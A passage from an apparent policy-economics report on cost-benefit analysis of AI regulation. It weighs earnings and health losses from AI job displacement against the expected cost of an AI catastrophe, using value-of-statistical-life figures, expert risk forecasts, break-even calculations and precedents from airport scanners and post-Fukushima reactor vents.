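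Seven extra deaths per 1,000 workers is not an extreme number over two decades. Suppose the workers would otherwise have died at an average rate of 5 per 1,000 a year, and that losing their jobs raises this rate by 10 percent for twenty years. That is 10 extra deaths per 1,000, valued at $120 billion before discounting. If the deaths are spread evenly and the first year is not discounted, their present value is about $92 billion at 3 percent and $68 billion at 7 percent. Adding the $30 billion brings the harm from displacement to $122 billion at 3 percent, which is worse than the catastrophe, and $98 billion at 7 percent, which is less bad. Neither total includes income weights.

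An analyst should hesitate to apply the Pennsylvania results without scaling them down, though. Davis and von Wachter call them "a very bad case scenario" because the recession of the early 1980s was especially deep in that state and the earnings losses were unusually large. They expect smaller effects in most other times and places. Studies in Sweden and Norway found higher death rates in the years after job loss, despite universal health insurance and generous benefits, but they contain little information about the long term. It is also unclear how well results for middle-aged men in Pennsylvania apply to a 24-year-old who never gets a first office job. It is probably best to leave deaths out of the main estimate and show beside it what one, five and ten extra deaths per 1,000 would add.

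Job loss also harms workers' families. Davis and von Wachter review studies in which children did worse at school after a parent lost a job, and in which a lasting fall in fathers' earnings reduced their sons' later earnings. Few analysts could put a defensible dollar figure on these losses, and they usually leave them for the written part of the analysis.

The effects on places are hard to measure without double counting. When displaced workers spend less, local shops lose customers, but shops elsewhere may gain them as the people who benefit from AI spend more. Falling house prices hurt owners but help buyers. The effect on the workers' own prospects is more certain. In Pennsylvania, workers who lost jobs around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, ended up losing $700 more per quarter than those around Philadelphia.

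### Which losses are real costs and which are transfers

A worker's lost pay is a real cost only if society as a whole ends up with less. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $15,000 a year to run and does the same work. The employer saves $35,000 a year, which goes to its owners or customers.

If the worker is idle for the year, the worker loses $50,000 and others gain $35,000. The net loss is the $15,000 cost of the software, because the worker's free time produces nothing in return (assuming the worker places no value on it). If the worker instead takes a job that pays $40,000, the worker loses only $10,000 while others still gain $35,000. The same decision by the employer then produces a net gain of $25,000.

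The idle worker's year has the same proportions as the displacement case, in which 70 percent of the loss reappears as gains to other people. The $30 billion net loss therefore fits a situation in which many displaced workers go a long time without work, or AI is expensive compared with what they could produce elsewhere. If most of them quickly found jobs at somewhat lower pay, an unweighted analysis would probably show a net gain, even though every displaced worker was worse off. An analyst with real data should first check which situation applies, because that determines whether displacement counts as a harm in the total.

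Lost skills are harder to classify. Lachowska and colleagues found that only 11 percent of displaced workers' lost earnings came from leaving an employer that paid more than others would for the same person. The rest seems to come mainly from skills that were useful in the old job but not in the new one, or from losing a particularly good match between worker and employer. When a factory closes, the lost skills are a real cost because the output they made possible disappears, but when software takes over the task, the output continues and part of the worker's loss becomes someone else's gain.

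Unemployment benefits are a transfer from taxpayers, so the analyst should subtract them from the worker's loss and add them to the government's costs. Ill health, early death and the effort of looking for work are losses to society as a whole.

### How impact analyses have treated job losses

Agencies have usually reported the number of jobs a rule would affect but left them out of the dollar total. Law professors Masur and Posner (2012) argued in *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies should estimate how much unemployment a rule will cause and put a dollar value on it, possibly more than $100,000 per worker. They criticised agencies that, by their account, predict a rule's job losses and then weaken or drop the rule if the number seems too high. Agencies did not reveal the limit or how they weighed jobs against the rule's net benefits.

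In *Does Regulation Kill Jobs?*, Posner suggests why agencies never adopted a dollar value for job loss. In standard economic models, a job loss costs society nothing, because the worker finds another job or investment moves to an industry where it creates new ones. Posner argues that these models overlook the skills that job loss destroys. He and his coauthor would also count unhappiness and the cost of searching for work, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Unemployment Costs of Regulation*.

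Masur and Posner wrote about rules that cause layoffs, but the same value per worker should apply to a rule that prevents them. At $100,000 per worker, an analyst would count a $10 billion benefit for a labour rule that saved 100,000 jobs and a $10 billion cost for a safety rule that eliminated 100,000 jobs. The analyst must still account for what other people gain or lose, because the $100,000 measures only the effect on the worker.

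The strongest reason for leaving jobs out is that other policies may keep total employment steady. Legal Planet's *Accounting For Job Loss* (2015) points out that if governments reliably hit their unemployment targets, they could fully counter a regulation's effect on jobs. A central bank might cut interest rates, for instance, and employers elsewhere would hire more people. The article also warns that an agency that counts job losses from regulation should count those from budget cuts and deregulation too, and some measures that free up markets would then fail a cost-benefit test.

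Full employment would weaken the case for counting job losses but not eliminate it. It would prevent most long-term idleness, the clearest real cost of job loss, but some displaced workers could still end up in worse jobs. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 percent still lost an average of 1.4 years of earnings, half as much as men who lost theirs when it was above 8 percent. An analyst who expects full employment should therefore use the estimates for periods of low unemployment rather than assume no loss.

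### Evidence on AI and jobs so far

As of mid-2026, the clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is in the hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do and compares employment in the more exposed ones with the rest.

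They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

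The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in exposed occupations at least as much as in others, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

The 19 percent figure compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in a comparison group, so it doesn't estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed. A graduate who becomes a warehouse supervisor instead of a programmer lowers the count in the first group and raises it in the second, which widens the gap even though nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. When they compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, they found a gap of 18 percentage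 points for young workers. The gap fell to 9 points when they accounted for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. With all their controls together, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. AI may still be responsible, since it may affect graduates most, but the cause could also be something else that has hurt graduates.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures how exposed each college subject's graduates are to AI, based on the jobs that earlier graduates took. In the version that the US Census Bureau published in September, employment among new graduates in the most exposed subjects initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

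How much such a graduate loses over a career depends on how long the gap lasts. In the past, Americans who graduated into a large recession earned about 10 percent less in their first year, and most of that loss faded over seven years. If the 13 percent gap closed steadily over the same period, a graduate who would have earned $50,000 a year would lose about $26,000 before discounting, roughly a quarter of the loss in the displacement case. Applying $100,000 to every young person not hired would therefore greatly overstate the harm, unless AI keeps improving and the gap never closes.

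In a larger estimate from November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, and the title of their report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, refers to the first steps of an office career.

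The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual white-collar employment and a trend line that assumes it would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, so it would be a mistake for an impact analysis to count 1.5 million workers as displaced by AI. The figure is more useful as an upper limit for office jobs up to now, and it makes the one million in the displacement case look like a plausible size for a future effect.

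Other researchers see little effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that young graduates work in occupations more exposed to AI, but this does not appear to be driving the weakness in the job market. The share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen slightly over three years and is still lower than it was in 2017. These findings are compatible with the payroll results, since a fall in hiring for some entry-level jobs can be too small to show up in data on all graduates.

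All of this describes the past, and AI systems have improved a great deal even since June 2026. The baseline for a new rule therefore has to rely on projections, which vary much more. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. The estimate includes moves caused by other kinds of automation and by economic change, and only some of those workers would be laid off.

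### What exposed workers earn

To apply income weights, an analyst needs to know what the displaced workers earn, and the evidence on this is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that occupations exposed to AI are more likely than others to require a degree. These occupations include software development, which pays well, and customer service, which does not. The university website Observatorio Global UDLAP reports a Brookings finding that 43 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs built their skills through routes other than a college degree.

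Workers in occupations exposed to AI won't necessarily lose their jobs. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70 percent of the decline in employment to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transport. This is one consultancy's forecast, but it implies that the people who have to change jobs could be much poorer than one would expect from a list of exposed occupations.

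If the $100,000 loss is between 1.06 and 2.82 years of previous earnings, as in the table above, the workers earned between about $35,000 and $94,000. The lower figure would fit clerical workers who lose their jobs in a deep recession, and the higher one professionals who lose theirs in a boom. A salary of $50,000 is a reasonable middle assumption and is a quarter of the income of the households that gain in the displacement case.

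Current pay can still be a poor guide to how well off workers are. A clerk on $35,000 may have a spouse who earns three times as much, and a newly qualified programmer with no job has a low income this year but good lifetime prospects. Household income averaged over several years is a better guide, and the analyst should use the same measure for the households that gain.

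## Putting a money value on a small chance of mass death

Economists can measure what layoffs cost because millions of people have lost jobs. No AI catastrophe has killed a large share of humanity, so an analyst has to build that figure from its parts:

value of a rule = cut in probability × deaths if the event happens × VSL ÷ (1 + r)^t

In the catastrophe case, 183 million deaths at $12 million each amount to a loss of $2,200 trillion, roughly 70 times what the American economy produces in a year. Multiplying that loss by 1 in 20,000 gives the $110 billion.

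If the deaths would come in ten years, discounting lowers that figure. A higher VSL raises it. The lowest and highest VSLs in this table are the ends of the range the US Department of Transportation used for 2021.

| VSL | Deaths now | Deaths in ten years, at 3 percent | Deaths in ten years, at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $64 billion | $48 billion | $33 billion |
| $12 million | $110 billion | $82 billion | $56 billion |
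| $16.5 million | $151 billion | $113 billion | $77 billion |

An analyst can change the result more than fourfold while keeping the probability the same. At the low end of that range, the catastrophe costs only slightly more than the $30 billion net loss in the displacement case.

### A $400 billion package against three kinds of catastrophe

The five-ninths figure in the catastrophe case comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population that should stay below 9 billion until 2035. They ask whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only American lives, would justify spending much more to prevent one.

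Their probabilities come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's AI figure is the product of a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it then ends in existential catastrophe. Together the three risks come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

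Shulman and Thornley propose measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They choose cautious values for the rest of the calculation. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

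They also calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. The benefit to those people alone is $517 billion, so the package passes even without counting benefits to future generations. With less cautious values (a cut of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

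This is a good argument for the whole package but weaker evidence for spending on AI safety. The itemised measures cost about $320 billion. Nearly all of that is for biodefence, including $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Using the same cautious values, an AI programme of that size would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Whether it would is a separate question from whether the whole package is worth buying.

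### Spending a share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 percent of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that large sacrifices are possible.

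If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

Jones then builds a model in which money removes only part of it. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. If society spends k years' worth of GDP on safety in total, the remaining risk is

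δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^k]

Here δ is the risk with no spending (1 percent in the main version), φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove (half), and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove (also half). Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

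Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

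These shares are hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person at a VSL of $10 million. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety that ten years' spending buys. If it counted all ten years' costs, the first dollar spent in the main version would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

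Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile, but that depends almost entirely on how much it reduces the risk, and the two papers differ widely on this. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of one year's GDP. In the main version of Jones's model, that much money would cut the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley assume. Their package also covers other risks, and pandemic defences may reduce risk more per dollar, but neither paper has data that could resolve the disagreement about AI.

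### Accepting some risk for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk would be worth taking for the faster growth that powerful AI could bring. (The title uses a slang term for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it.)

In the model, a benevolent planner chooses for everyone. If AI never takes over the main economic decisions, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If it does take over, growth could reach 30 percent, but there is some chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future well-being at 3 percent a year and accepts the gamble only if it raises expected well-being.

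The answer depends overwhelmingly on the elasticity of marginal utility.

| Elasticity of marginal utility | Largest risk of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent, or about 1 in 87,000 |

Above an elasticity of 1, well-being in this model has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. People who are already close to the ceiling have little to gain from growth and everything to lose. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. (One passage in their paper gives the result as 0.0028 percent, but their table and summary have 0.28.)

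The acceptable risk depends heavily on how close people are to the ceiling, and the paper assumes they are extremely close. Its published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level needed to survive, as if a person could live on one dollar a year. If survival cost $1,000 a year, today's consumption would be only 47 times that level, and the same formula with an elasticity of 1.5 would accept a risk of about 9 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore too sensitive to this assumption to use as a safety limit in an impact analysis.

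An analyst who gives more weight to poorer workers' losses by using a high elasticity of marginal utility, such as the 1.4 in the 2023 Circular A-4, should use the same elasticity to value growth. Doing so also makes risking extinction for growth look worse.

### Where the probabilities come from

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioning 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed 1,321 answers to one version of the question and found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

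An analyst who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because a few high answers raise the expected number of deaths, but one who thinks the highest answers are careless would use the median. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the estimated risk, without any new evidence about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, collected from a panel in May and June 2026, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

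*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. Its threshold for catastrophe is far lower than the others. An outcome counts if it causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is the amount the workers lose in the displacement case. The experts thought five risks, including unemployment and inequality, were at least 10 percent likely to become catastrophic even with practical safeguards.

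Individual estimates attract the most attention and vary the most. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes several from autumn 2026.

| Who | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no end date | Median 5 percent; the middle 90 percent of answers run from 0 to 70 percent | Kauk |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people | 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050, 2 percent by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
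| Same panel, rapid progress | Same event | 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050, 10 percent by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 272 experts, 2025 | "Dangerous capabilities" of AI cause a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5 percent | Saeri and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | More than 10 percent | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
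| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70 percent | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | AI "doom" | Less than 0.01 percent | Growiec and Prettner |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That could include events that kill few people. Permanent disempowerment, which the researchers' survey combines with extinction, need not kill anyone, and analysts cannot use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to price it.

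People also disagree when asked the same question. Kauk notes that in a forecasting tournament reported in 2023, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) and subject experts differed by roughly a factor of ten. Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, with much less disagreement, but Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and the models' training, so they are not an independent check.

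The 2026 panel's figures are the easiest to use because the event, the period and the pace of AI progress are stated. If the catastrophe killed exactly 10 percent of Americans, the loss would be about $396 trillion at a VSL of $12 million. The panel's probabilities for 2030 give an expected cost of $317 billion with slow progress and about $4 trillion with rapid progress. To be worth $110 billion before discounting, a rule would have to remove about a third of the risk in the slow case but only 3 percent in the rapid one. An analyst should show both cases and say which pace of progress the baseline for job losses assumes, since the risk estimate and the baseline ought to assume the same pace.

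### Applying a price from small risks to a large one

Because the VSL comes from choices about tiny risks, analysts should not apply it to large ones. At $12 million per life, avoiding a 10 percent chance of death would be worth $1.2 million to each person. Most people could not pay that. Willingness to pay has to level off as it approaches the total a person owns or can borrow.

For most rules, this objection is weaker than it looks. The relevant quantity is the change in each person's risk, which does not depend on how many people would die together. Removing the whole risk in the catastrophe case reduces each American's chance of death by 1 in 36,000, which is smaller than many of the job risks behind the VSL. Shulman and Thornley's package reduces it by more, about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, but that is still only about 1 in 18,000 a year.

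The objection applies to anyone who values the removal of a 5 or 10 percent risk by simple multiplication. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by asking what share of consumption the planner would give up, which cannot exceed 100 percent. With an elasticity of 1 and growth of 30 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The figure can therefore still be large when it is limited to what people can pay.

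Another way to test the VSL is to value years of life instead. Shulman and Thornley find that their 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion at $100,000 for each healthy year of life, barely more than the package's maximum cost. At $50,000, a figure American health researchers often cite, the cut would be worth half as much and the cautious version would fail. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s. They also argue that the VSL may be too low here, since British and American officials have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths, and a death from famine or an engineered disease may be just as unpleasant.

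### How much risk a policy removes

The least supported number in these calculations is usually the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. To defend their estimate, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that match what we know about our own, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, but gives no evidence that the package would achieve it. They acknowledge that a full defence would not fit in the chapter. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is no better supported.

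Shulman and Thornley's best reply is that the threshold for passing a cost-benefit test is low, and that for pandemics an analyst can largely avoid the problem. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that, so the measures could pass even if the analyst counted only the benefit of preventing another pandemic like Covid-19. Any protection against a worse one would be an extra benefit.

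An analyst could sometimes defend an AI rule in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Participants most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause such events. If a testing requirement prevents accidents of this kind, regulators should eventually be able to observe the difference, and the analyst can count those benefits before adding any value for reducing the risk of mass death.

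This will not work for a rule aimed only at an AI system that escapes human control, because smaller accidents may provide little evidence of whether the rule works. Such a rule could even raise the risk, for example by pushing development towards less careful companies. An analyst can calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to cover its cost, but must still judge whether it would achieve that reduction.

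### Several catastrophes at once

A further problem arises when a government faces several possible catastrophes. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work Jones cites, found in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that the government can go wrong by valuing each one separately and preventing every one that passes a cost-benefit test.

Suppose the elasticity of marginal utility is 2, and people would permanently give up 20 percent of their consumption to eliminate either of two threats. In Martin and Pindyck's model, they would give up only 33 percent to eliminate both. Once the first threat is gone, people expect a richer future, so they would give up a smaller share of their current consumption, about 17 percent, to eliminate the second. If eliminating each threat costs 18 percent, both projects pass when considered alone, but the government should carry out only one.

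An agency can reasonably value a single AI rule on its own, because the whole expected cost in the catastrophe case is about a third of 1 percent of GDP, far too little to change how people value other protections. Programmes that cost several percent of GDP, like those Jones considers, are too large for a government to value this way.

Shulman and Thornley show that their whole package passes a cost-benefit test, but it could pass even if the wastewater network or the AI programme did not. Each measure has to add more benefit than it costs, so an analyst should compare a large package with versions that leave out one measure at a time.

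## Deciding when the probability cannot be estimated

An analyst who cannot defend any particular probability of catastrophe can still use break-even analysis, which finds the probability at which the expected cost of a catastrophe equals the cost it is weighed against. The analyst then only has to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower.

### Finding the break-even probability

The analyst first settles what displacement costs, which in the displacement case is $30 billion net or $100 billion gross. The next figure is the loss if the catastrophe actually happens, $2,200 trillion, with no probability attached. Dividing the first by the second gives the break-even probability:

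$30 billion ÷ $2,200 trillion = about 1 in 73,000

$100 billion ÷ $2,200 trillion = 1 in 22,000

The catastrophe is the larger harm on either measure if its probability is above 1 in 22,000, and displacement is the larger harm on both if that probability is below 1 in 73,000. In between, the ranking depends on whether the analyst subtracts the $70 billion that other households gain. The 1-in-20,000 chance in the catastrophe case is above both thresholds, but only slightly above the higher one.

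The thresholds move when the assumptions about the loss change.

| Assumption | Loss if the event happens | Break-even against $30 billion | Break-even against $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe case as defined | $2,200 trillion | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| VSL of $7 million | $1,283 trillion | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| VSL of $16.5 million | $3,025 trillion | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
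| Only 10 percent of Americans die | $396 trillion | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Deaths abroad count too | $54,000 trillion | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 540,000 |

Most published forecasts of an AI catastrophe are well above these thresholds, so an analyst who trusts the forecasts even loosely can rank the two harms without choosing a particular forecast. Someone who puts the chance at "less than 0.01 percent", or 1 in 10,000, has to be more specific, because that range includes most of the thresholds in the table.

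An analyst who accepts the 1-in-20,000 chance but doubts the forecast of job losses can use the same division to find how many workers AI would have to displace for their losses to equal $110 billion. At a net loss of $30,000 per worker, the number is about 3.7 million.

### American guidance on the technique

The 2003 Circular A-4, which is in force again, tells agencies to carry out a break-even analysis when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) said only that agencies might consider one, but it was more useful on catastrophes because it advised them to focus on the change in probability. An agency may know roughly how bad an event would be without knowing how much a rule would reduce its probability. It can then report how large a reduction would be needed for the rule to break even.

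OMB also showed how to handle two unknowns, in this case how many absences a pollution rule would prevent and what each missed day is worth. The rule in its example costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths valued at $190 million, so it needs another $10 million in benefits to break even. Pollution also makes 100,000 people miss two days of work or school a year. If the rule prevented all of those absences, it would break even if each day were worth $50. If it prevented a tenth of them, each day would have to be worth $500.

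For an AI safety rule, the two unknowns are the chance of a catastrophe without the rule and the share of that chance the rule would remove. This table shows the calculation for a rule that costs $10 billion.

| Chance of the catastrophe without the rule | Share of it the rule must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.045 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.45 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 percent |
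| 1 in 20,000 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45 percent |
| Below 1 in 220,000 | The rule cannot break even |

The small percentages at the top can mislead, because a low threshold is not evidence that a rule would meet it. A requirement to file a form that nobody reads, for example, removes none of the risk. OMB warned agencies not to give the impression that they know whether net benefits are positive or negative when they don't. An agency should publish the threshold along with its reasons for thinking the rule would meet it, such as test results or past accidents that the rule would have prevented.

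### Break-even analysis in homeland-security rules

American agencies have the most practice with this method in counter-terrorism, where they also lack reliable probabilities. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* reports that security rules largely did not receive the analysis required for other major rules, partly because the probabilities and consequences involved were so poorly understood. The Department of Homeland Security turned to break-even analysis instead.

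The rule on airport body scanners shows what this can add. In 2011 a federal court ordered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to put the scanners, which were already in use, through the normal public comment process. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that the proposed rule didn't estimate how much scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack, or even include a break-even analysis.

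TSA included a break-even analysis in the final rule. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016), a review by Congress's audit office, the scanners would cost about $2.1 billion over ten years. To cover that cost, they had to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. The cost averages about $215 million a year, so these intervals imply direct losses of roughly $1.1 billion to $5 billion per attack. TSA left out indirect losses and damage to the wider economy. Including them would have made the threshold easier to meet.

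Readers can at least debate whether terrorists would otherwise bring down an airliner every 23 years, but the analysis does not establish how many attacks the scanners prevent or whether attackers would choose another target. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017), but its brief memorandum deferred to TSA on national security and did not discuss the break-even figures. The decision is therefore little help in predicting how a court would treat an AI rule that rested on such figures, especially if the agency issuing it had no security role.

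TSA also used the method, with four attack scenarios, for a proposed rule on the security of large private aircraft. The Mercatus Center gave that analysis four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty and zero for evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked. An analysis of an AI rule could easily get the same scores, because an analyst can vary the assumed size of a catastrophe without learning whether a safety test prevents one.

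Agencies do not always quantify a rule's benefits. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, United States Coast Guard* (2025) describes a rule on the cybersecurity of ships and ports that costs about $139 million a year. The Coast Guard could not put a value on the benefits, which include a lower chance of a cyber incident, so it described them in words. Such a description is easier to judge alongside an estimate of how often the rule would have to prevent a plausible loss to cover its cost. For a $1.4 billion incident, that is about once every ten years.

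### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar decision with far better data than any AI regulator has. In March 2011, three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Thirty-one American reactors had containment buildings of the same or a similar type, which are small and can fail if pressure builds during an accident. A vent lets operators release the pressure, but the gas may carry radioactive material. A filter on the vent catches most of that material.

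NRC staff compared the options in a November 2012 paper, SECY-12-0157. A filtered vent would cost about $15 million per reactor. To estimate the benefits, the staff multiplied the estimated chance of a severe accident by the radiation doses and property damage that a filter would prevent. These quantifiable benefits alone did not exceed the costs, mainly because the staff estimated that a severe accident was very unlikely.

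They recommended the filters anyway. Their main argument was defence in depth, the principle that a nuclear plant should have several independent layers of protection in case the estimates for one of them are wrong. They also cited the uncertainty in the accident estimates and the fact that several other countries already had filters. Operators with a filter might vent earlier, because they would be less afraid of contaminating the surrounding area.

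The commissioners accepted only part of this. In March 2013 they required vents that would keep working during a severe accident, a much cheaper change, and asked the staff to study filtering as a possible separate rule. They also wanted clearer guidance on how far staff could rely on unquantified factors. In August 2015, after more analysis suggested that filters would add little to safety, the commissioners ended work on the rule.

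A break-even calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a severe accident each year and 25 years left to run. The total chance is about 1 in 2,000, so, ignoring discounting, a $15 million filter breaks even if it would prevent $30 billion of damage in an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion, but a large part of that was for dismantling the reactors, which a filter would not have avoided. Whether the filter is worth its cost depends on how costly an American accident would be and how much of the release would go through the vent.

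The US Department of Transportation decided differently on a smaller risk. It required cars to give drivers a better view behind them, even though the quantified benefits fell short of the costs. Its reasons included the deaths of very young children, the lifelong anguish of parents who had run over their own child, and easier parking. Sunstein, a law professor who once ran OIRA, discusses the rule in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014).

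Both agencies had reasons to adopt a rule despite unfavorable numbers, and they reached opposite results on the more expensive option. Unquantified reasons can therefore be enough to get an AI rule adopted, but an agency cannot count on that. The car rule had an advantage because everyone could picture the accident and each year's deaths showed it was real.

### Why extreme outcomes can overwhelm the total

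Break-even analysis is simplest when there is one catastrophe of a known size. A real analysis has to cover many possible sizes, and the rarest may contribute most of the expected loss.

Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of costing at least $1 trillion, and that the chance of a larger loss is

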